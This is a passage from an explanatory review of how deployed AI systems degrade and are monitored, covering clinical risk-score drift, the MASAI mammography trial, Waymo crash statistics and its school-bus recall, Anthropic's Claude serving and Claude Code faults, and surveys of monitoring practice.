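corrected share of correct alerts = observed share + (cases prevented because of the model) / (number of alerts).

In the example, this is 15% + 15/100 = 30%. The correction recovered the true values in their simulations. But in a real hospital, researchers would have to estimate how many cases the treatment prevented, and that estimate could be wrong if something missing from the records influenced both treatment and outcome. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes. Hospitals could instead hide the scores for a random sample of patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model.

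Treatment can also make a model look better. The Sepsis-3 label requires an order for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may be recorded as sepsis, and the alert will then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the second version replaced the first, which makes a large new bias less likely. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version, so the earlier rate may have included the same kind of bias.

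### Risk models over several years

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. They recalculated it for more than five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUC remained stable.

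Nearly all of this decline came from the outcome rate, which fell from 3.76% to 2.97% of all veterans. The score is a percentile, so it flags about 10% of veterans however healthy they are. In 2016 the flagged group included 48.4% of the veterans who were hospitalized or died. If that share had stayed the same, the proportion of correct flags in 2020 would have been 48.4% × 2.97% / 9.99%, or about 14.4%. The ranking of patients had hardly changed. Some of the decline may also reflect a change in what the label meant, because people stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

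The timing suggests that a drift detector would have been late. About two thirds of the decline had already occurred among veterans scored in December 2019, but most of the large changes in the inputs, such as more telehealth and fewer office visits, appeared between then and December 2020. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, the decline was no smaller.

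Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined four models over 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation, which kept the models and their alert thresholds unchanged. The table gives the AUC and the calibration slope before release, in the first six months of use and afterwards. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means high predictions tend to be too high relative to low ones.

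| Model | AUC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Outcome after a CT or MR scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

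For the first two models, the problem showed up in calibration months before it did in the AUC. But calculating calibration requires the patients' outcomes, so it can't provide a warning without labels.

Kopanitsa also examined signals that need no labels. Calibration tended to be worse when more input fields were missing or data arrived later, but it had little relation to changes in patient demographics. Many of the missing fields were recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. Service faults of this kind can therefore be an early sign of degradation in hospitals. But missing data and poor calibration both increased gradually, so they could correlate without one causing the other. The study measured these correlations and did not test alarms, so it gives no false alarm rate.

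A change in the inputs can also be harmless. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services uses to choose chronically ill patients for nursing visits. In mid-2023 its monitor detected a shift in one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The test had little influence on the model's score, so the shift was real but did not indicate that the model's performance had degraded.

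There is less evidence for models that read medical images. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report that the Mayo Clinic has deployed 17 of its own radiology algorithms, and note that few published accounts describe how monitoring works in practice. Labels may also become scarcer as software does more of the work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that when software reports an X-ray alone, there is no radiologist's reading to check it against. The paper suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of these X-rays.

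### Mammograms read by radiologists with software

A trial can avoid some of these problems by assigning patients at random. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and the software helped them find suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the whole system, including the rule for assigning one or two radiologists.

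The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the standard group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, in which the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

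These figures do not show how many cancers the radiologists missed, and some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which cause symptoms between a clear screening and the next one. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Some are missed cancers, while others grow quickly or do not show up on a mammogram.

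Interval cancers take time to appear, so although the trial began in 2021 and published its first safety analysis in 2023, its interval-cancer results came only in January 2026. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

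Even a trial of this size contains few interval cancers. The detection rates and percentages imply about 82 in the AI-supported group and 94 in the other. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. This is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, which was the main concern in the trial. Researchers would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

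The software can also change before the result arrives. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looked like an improvement on screen-detected cancers, which can be counted soonest, but not on interval cancers, which take years to count. If an update made the software worse at finding cancers that radiologists also tend to miss, a screening programme might not notice for years.

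### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo's driverless taxis offer the most field data on self-driving cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. The researchers, who work at Waymo, used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Their human benchmark includes only crashes of the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same areas.

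The taxis had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The table shows their results for intersections, where the total reduction was largest, alongside two earlier comparisons. The second of these is Di Lillo and colleagues' study of insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises both comparisons.

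| Study | Miles | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| | | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| | | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections | 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) |
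| | | The same, with an airbag deployment | 91% (76% to 98%) |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they also depend on the benchmark. People often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers adjusted the human rates upwards. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, so Di Lillo and colleagues made a second comparison with recent cars that have driver-assistance features. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

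Trips matched by area and road type can still differ. Waymo decides where and when its taxis drive, so they may avoid some conditions that human drivers face. The mix of trips can also change as the service expands. For example, if the taxis begin to drive more on motorways, their crash rate per mile may fall even if they drive no better.

Deaths are still too rare to compare the taxis with human drivers. The taxis had driven about 200 million miles by February 2026, short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the recent US rates in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers would cause only two or three deaths over 200 million miles. The national rate includes driving on fast rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

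The crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash, such as the illegal passing of school buses that led to a recall.

### Company data and software updates

The published comparisons rely heavily on Waymo, which supplies the mileage, files the crash reports and employs the researchers. Insurance claims are a partly independent check, because people outside Waymo make them. But Gode and Victor, who co-wrote the 2025 crash study, also helped write an earlier insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues.

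*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections, and over the same distance a driverless fleet has 20, two of them at intersections. The share at intersections falls from 30% to 10%. The paper reports that its results agree with the large reductions at intersections in Waymo's study. But the share would also fall to 10% if the fleet still had 30 crashes at intersections and had 270 elsewhere. Evidence that crash rates fell must therefore come from a study that measures rates, though the mix can support it.

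Like the running risk, a crash rate over all miles responds slowly to late changes such as a software update. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles for 50 million miles, compared with four per million for human drivers, and an update then doubles the fleet's rate. After ten million more miles, the fleet has had 70 injury crashes in 60 million miles, so its published advantage over human drivers has fallen only from 75% to 71%. The change is much clearer in the miles since the update, which had 20 injury crashes instead of the ten expected at the old rate. An outside researcher can make that comparison only if the company publishes mileage and crashes for each software version.

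## Failures that passed testing and how they were noticed

In September 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving past stopped school buses after a software update, but they hit nobody, so their crash rates did not reveal the problem. In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about poor answers from its Claude language models to changes in the software around the models. Testing before release did not stop any of these changes.

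### How an update sent taxis past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and to stay stopped while its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus, is out. Waymo's cars had failed to do so, and the company explained why in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls. According to the filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the behaviour began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

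The release changed how Waymo's software predicted what other road users would do. An older feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo had used the older feature without this result before the release.

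The fault therefore lay at the subsystem level, in how the new predictions and the old feature interacted. The new method could have predicted traffic more accurately on average and still caused the violations. Waymo's filing does not name the tests the August release had passed.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

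NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, close to children who were getting off. The report led NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged that similar incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the last car's update.

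### The cameras on Austin's buses

Much of the remaining evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. Hoodline's *Austin parents rip Waymo as robotaxis blow past school buses* (2026) reports that district officials noticed the pattern in this footage, not through complaints from bus drivers. They counted 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

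Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, and the Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had documented none. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses had cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car. The higher count in Austin therefore doesn't show that the cars drove worse there. Koopman suggests that other districts consider installing cameras before robotaxis arrive.

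The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused. In a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the company said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. But that figure covers all driving, not specifically stops for school buses.

### Violations after the repair

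Waymo filed its recall on 10 December 2025. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which belonged to Waymo and already had the new software. The company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that the district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

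Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed. The district's 19 clips ran only to 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025), and the last cars did not get the update until 17 November. If the five were among the 19, they may have involved cars that still had the old software. Later incidents are stronger evidence. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

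That month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, opened its own investigation. The preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describe an incident on 12 January with a different immediate cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

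The November update had changed how the software weighed waiting against blocking the bus. In January the car waited, but it started moving again after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. This was a system-level failure, because the system includes the remote staff. A test of the driving software alone might have counted this encounter as a success, because the car had stopped and requested help.

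Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers makes some sense. The comparison needs a rate for each, but outsiders don't know the number of violations or how often Waymo's cars have met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for every vehicle, and how the company had first learned of each incident, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, while Waymo claims that its updated cars are better than human drivers.

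The violations continued into spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* dates one to 25 March 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

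This shows that the problem persisted, but the repair may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car got the update, and the period afterwards lasted almost a year. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the actual total as confidential and has not found that the repair failed.

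Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. As of early December 2026, NHTSA has not announced a result, and Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

Koopman also asked whether the behaviour was old or new. In its filing, Waymo attributes it to the August release. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but it drove them with different software, so they were poor evidence about this behaviour.

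### An unchanged model on faulty servers

Anthropic's language models write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software picks one of the most likely. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of hardware, and a router assigns each request to a server.

In August 2025 some users began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three faults in this surrounding software:

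- *Wrong servers.* From 5 August, the router sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system shared out its load made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
- *Corrupted output.* On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on one kind of server. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question.
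- *Lost tokens.* A change on 25 or 26 August exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the likeliest token.

An attempted repair led to the lost tokens. In December 2024, engineers had found a similar problem and worked around it. In August they rewrote the code and, believing they had removed the root cause, took out the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler fault. This fault depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

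Before releasing such changes, Anthropic usually ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, had engineers try the model, and gave the new version to a small group first. These steps did not isolate the faults, and the company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the final answer to a test question may still be right. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

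The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change.

A calculation shows why users could notice a fault that an evaluation missed. Suppose the model fails 20% of test tasks on the right servers and 40% on the wrong ones. These failure rates are invented, but the shares of misrouted requests come from Anthropic. The last column applies the earlier formula to a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

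| Who is measuring | Share of requests on wrong servers | Failure rate | Tasks needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of all traffic, early August | 0.8% | 20.16% | About 390,000 |
| Evaluation of all traffic, worst hour | 16% | 23.2% | About 1,000 |
| User whose requests all go to wrong servers | 100% | 40% | About 30 |

The last row describes a real situation, because the routing was "sticky". Once the router sent a user to a wrong server, it tended to send that user's next messages there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. An evaluation that sent its questions straight to a correctly configured server would not have detected this fault, however many questions it contained.

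Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on its own platform by 16 September. On 2 September it rolled back the change that had corrupted output. It rolled back the change that had caused lost tokens for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. It could not reproduce the lost tokens on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. When complaints began again the next spring, it checked its servers and found them unaffected.

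### Three changes to Claude Code

Those complaints concerned Claude Code, which lets Claude read, write and run code for a developer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, identifies three changes to the product:

| Change | In use | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
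| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found |
| A limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | No decline found |

Reasoning effort determines how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At the high setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests measured the loss of quality, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it. Users could still choose the high setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. To correct this mistake, Anthropic needed evidence about users' preferences, which more testing of the model would not have provided.

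An ordinary programming error caused Claude to lose its old reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that at each step Claude can see why it edited a file or ran a command. If a session had been idle for an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and users reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the program could no longer reuse stored work.

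This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions and of the whole program, and trial use by staff. The error occurred only in sessions that had been idle, so tests that start a fresh session would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made the error hard to reproduce. One was on an internal server, and the other changed the display in a way that hid the error in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

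Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, a reviewer based on the newer Opus 4.7 model found the error, but one based on Opus 4.6 did not. This tested only one known error, so it does not show how many other errors the reviewer would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

The limit on length was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that the product gives Claude before the user's request, to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the models more widely. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the instruction than without it.

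A 3% drop is easy to miss. If the success rate falls from 80% to 77%, an evaluation with 200 tasks has only about a 30% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 1,100 tasks. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out. The 3% figure is uncertain. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, and when engineers run many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed a drop.

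### Users' complaints as a signal

Anthropic began investigating the Claude Code problems in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced them. One reason was that many employees used a version built for testing new features rather than the public one. Anthropic credits users with enabling it to find and fix the problems, particularly those who sent specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

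An AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026), and several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Such complaints show dissatisfaction but don't help an engineer distinguish between three overlapping causes.

One user supplied better evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by Claude and found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away. Detecting this shift doesn't require labelling the resulting code as correct or incorrect, because the session files record the order of the actions. The shift could also have a harmless cause, such as a user's tasks becoming simpler.

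Neither postmortem gives a false alarm rate for complaints. Readers could calculate one only if Anthropic published how many people complain in months when nothing is wrong. Some user reports also remain unconfirmed. For example, InfoQ mentions a user who believed the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

### Testing the live product and releasing in stages

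The table compares how long each fault lasted, measured from the change to its repair. The exception is Waymo's, which is measured from when the faulty release came into wide use.

| Fault | Where it lay | Main signals | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | New predictions combined with an old feature, later also remote assistance | Field monitoring, bus cameras, news | About 9 weeks, with violations after the repair |
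| Wrong servers | Router | Users | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | Server setting | Users | 8 days |
| Lost tokens | Compiler | Users | 9 to 18 days |
| Lower reasoning effort | Default setting | Users | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning | Session software | Users | 15 days |
| Limit on length | System prompt | Users, then a broader evaluation | 4 days |

No case began with a change to Claude itself, and the Waymo fault appeared only when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature. Repeating the component tests would therefore have helped little. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, so that the test questions pass through the same router, settings and compiler as real requests. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters.

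The later faults in Claude Code were in the program that sends requests to the servers, so testing the servers alone would not have caught them. In response, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. Testing can still miss a fault if it doesn't include the situation that causes it. For example, a continuous test of Claude Code would miss the deleted reasoning unless some of its sessions sat idle for more than an hour.

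Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (waiting times before wider release) for changes that might reduce quality. If 5% of users get a change first, engineers can compare them with the other 95% on the same days. This comparison removes much of the normal variation that made the complaints hard to interpret, and the small rollout limits the harm while the comparison runs.

However, a gradual rollout detects only faults that are common enough to appear in the first group. Waymo linked 12 citations over 50 days to its fault. If 5% of the fleet had been running the faulty release, there would have been about one citation every 12 weeks. The August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known violation came after that. Anthropic was also already trying changes on small groups in 2025.

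To catch failures in rare situations, engineers need to look for those situations specifically. Waymo could replay recordings of its cars waiting for school buses through each new release, and check whether the software would start the car moving before the stop arm folded in. An open-loop test is enough for this, as it is for checking when the braking car first brakes. After release, the company could track violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which safety engineers would call a safety performance indicator. Neither check would have caught the remote assistant's mistake unless it included the assistant.

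### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Three published cases cannot show how often faults get through testing without the number of changes each company released and the number its tests rejected. Three bad changes to Claude Code in those two months would be 3% of the total if Anthropic made 100 changes, but 0.3% if it made 1,000.

The cases also don't show that users usually notice faults before a company's own monitoring does. For example, 100 faults might pass testing. The company's monitors find 80, which engineers repair quietly, users find 15, and nobody finds the other five. If only the 15 cause a public dispute, a reader of public accounts would wrongly conclude that users find every fault. The five that nobody finds may be the most dangerous, but no account would include them.

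The choice of the school-bus case is also somewhat arbitrary, because Waymo issued several other recalls in 2026. One NHTSA notice concerns cars that might drive into standing water on faster roads, and another concerns cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. For both, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a repair, which it had refused to do around Austin's schools. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports two more that November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. The school-bus fault was therefore not the only one to reach the road, but the number of recalls also depends on how readily a company reports its faults.

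The companies wrote most of the technical explanations themselves. Outsiders can check some of the dates and symptoms against bus footage or their own session files, but not whether the companies found every cause. The remote assistant's answer became known because the NTSB investigated one incident in which nobody was hurt.

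## Surveys and interviews on current practice

Published accounts of failures show what a few companies did after something went wrong. To learn about ordinary practice, researchers have interviewed developers, held workshops, reviewed the literature and read the tests in public code.

### How nine driving companies combine their tests

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test self-driving systems, each at a different company, in six countries. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. Seven of the interviewees were contacts of the researchers, who found the other two by approaching companies. Public calls on LinkedIn and X recruited nobody. Each interview lasted about an hour.

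Eight of the nine described "X-in-the-loop" testing, in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones. For the braking car, engineers might first run the software in a simulator, then on the car's own computer with simulated camera signals, and later in a real car that reacts to simulated pedestrians. Test tracks add real sensors in controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that nobody thought to simulate.

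Teams don't use the test environments in a fixed order, and they return to the simulator when the software or the scenarios change. They choose an environment based on the evidence it can provide. A simulator that is good enough for testing the planner may be useless for testing the detector because it reproduces shadows and reflections badly. Simulation also can't reveal a failing cable or a late signal, so interviewees still relied on physical tests to find these faults, despite the cost and danger.

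One engineer explained that developers usually build a model with a toolkit such as PyTorch, then compress and convert it to run on the car's smaller computer. The converted model may behave differently, so the results of component tests run before conversion may not hold for the detector in the car. Companies therefore repeat the simulations after conversion.

### How teams decide that they have tested enough

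The interviewees used several criteria. One compared results with requirements the team had set before testing, and two used measures of performance and scenario coverage. Two relied partly on experience when the results were inconclusive, and two said time and resources also limited how much they tested.

Two interviewees described collecting road data until the car had behaved as expected over many miles. One's company released its system in stages, with a mileage target for each. The other found it hard to say how many miles were enough. Kalra and Paddock's calculation gives the required mileage once someone has chosen an acceptable failure rate, but the interviewees had no agreed definition of "safe enough". One interviewee treated official certification scenarios as a minimum and the record of human drivers as a higher standard.

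Song and colleagues identified 13 problems that weaken confidence in the results. The interviewees had partial remedies for many of them, such as adding situations from road data to the scenario collection. They had no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria for a whole system, to argue that a learned component is safe, or to deal with failures that engineers can't reproduce.

One interviewee had trouble getting complete logs from cars in other regions, partly because laws restrict moving data across borders. If the braking car began to brake for no reason in another country, its manufacturer might know about the complaints but lack the recordings needed to find the cause.

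### What the NIST workshops identified

The NIST study by Rao and colleagues covers many more organisations and focuses on generative AI. The team held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the findings into six categories of monitoring, which the table applies to the braking car.

| Category | Question | Example |
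|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The detector's error rate on recent labelled pictures |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Blocked cameras and late pictures |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Whether drivers understand a warning |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with the software |
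| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether the car still meets the federal braking standard |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Pedestrian injuries across the country |

Degradation belongs mainly to the first category, where the study lists drift detection as a notable difficulty. For operational monitoring, it lists the difficulty of keeping logs across distributed infrastructure. A request to a language model may pass through a router, several servers and a safety filter, each with its own log. Engineers who can't join these logs may notice that answers have become worse but not know where the fault is, which is one way a routing fault like Anthropic's could stay hidden.

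A third barrier, common to all the categories, is that organisations share too little information about incidents, data and model components. Suppose ten manufacturers use similar detectors, and once a year in each fleet a detector dangerously fails to detect a person in a wheelchair. Pooling their reports would reveal a pattern that no manufacturer could see from its own single incident.

The participants also left basic questions open, including how often to monitor and how much of the work to automate. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most developers do, so the study is a good guide to the problems specialists recognise, but it does not show what share of organisations have them.

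### What monitoring methods and tools cover

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are "grey literature", such as preprints and company websites. Tool websites make up 39 of the 57. An earlier review by largely the same team, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), covers 136 studies. It leaves out large language models and includes methods that researchers had tried only in the laboratory.

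The 2025 review recorded the goals of each study. Detecting a fall in model performance was the most common, in 45 of the 136 studies, followed by continuous evaluation of quality in 35 and safe, reliable operation in 27. Only 12 aimed to diagnose problems, eight to monitor with few or no labels, and one to spare engineers from too many alerts. (The review's own percentages are lower because they are shares of all the goals it counted, and many studies had several.)

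The 2026 review recorded what the sources monitor, which data they use and how they respond:

| | Common | Less common or rare |
|---|---|---|
| What they monitor | Speed, errors and cost of the service; shifts in inputs and outputs; unsafe content | Fairness; effects on the business; changes in the correct answer for a given input |
| Signals for detection | Inputs, model outputs, reference data | True labels, human feedback |
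| What follows | Alerts and dashboards | Automatic blocking of outputs, automatic retraining |

Only two of the 94 sources covered monitoring for concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. The 2025 review lists methods for it from 17 studies, but some of those methods only compare distributions. The two reviews also chose their sources differently, so the drop from 17 to two does not show that developers lost interest. The prominence of unsafe content in 2026 does not establish a trend either, because 50 of the newer review's sources cover generative AI, which the older review excluded.

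Monitoring is mostly automated only up to the alert. The only automatic responses in the 2026 review were blocking an output and retraining the model. Rollback to an earlier version, which ended several of Anthropic's faults, was not among them. Finding the cause is still mostly manual. Tracing a fault to the right component was the most commonly named problem, in 31 sources, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30.

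Tracing is hard partly because most monitors cover only part of a system. Naveed and colleagues divided systems into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps of an AI agent, the servers and the application. Eight sources covered four layers and none covered all five, though only agent systems have the third layer. If ghost braking increased in the braking car, a monitor that covered only the detector could not show whether the detector had got worse or the radar was faulty.

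### How often anyone has tested the monitors

Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 include a test on stored data or in controlled conditions, and only nine include a test in live production. That last number is surprisingly low, since the review accepted a method only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was evidence of real deployment.

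Similarly, the 2025 review classed 18 of 136 studies (13%) as industrial evaluation, a category that is broader because it includes surveys of practitioners. The two reviews share authors, so their agreement is not fully independent, but both indicate that developers often have to choose a monitor without knowing how well it works in use.

Vendors tend to offer evidence of popularity. Coralogix, for example, states that more than 4,000 teams use its product. This may be good evidence that the product is convenient, but it doesn't show what share of real failures the product detects or its false alarm rate. Fifteen sources in the 2026 review named badly set thresholds and poor alerts as a problem, even though 19 offered ways to improve them.

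The reviews count publications, so their counts don't measure how many companies use a method. But the 2026 review includes 16 studies of practitioners, with 720 people in surveys, 126 in interviews and 97 in focus groups and a workshop. Two of these studies used both interviews and a survey, so some people may be counted twice.

### Tests in open-source projects

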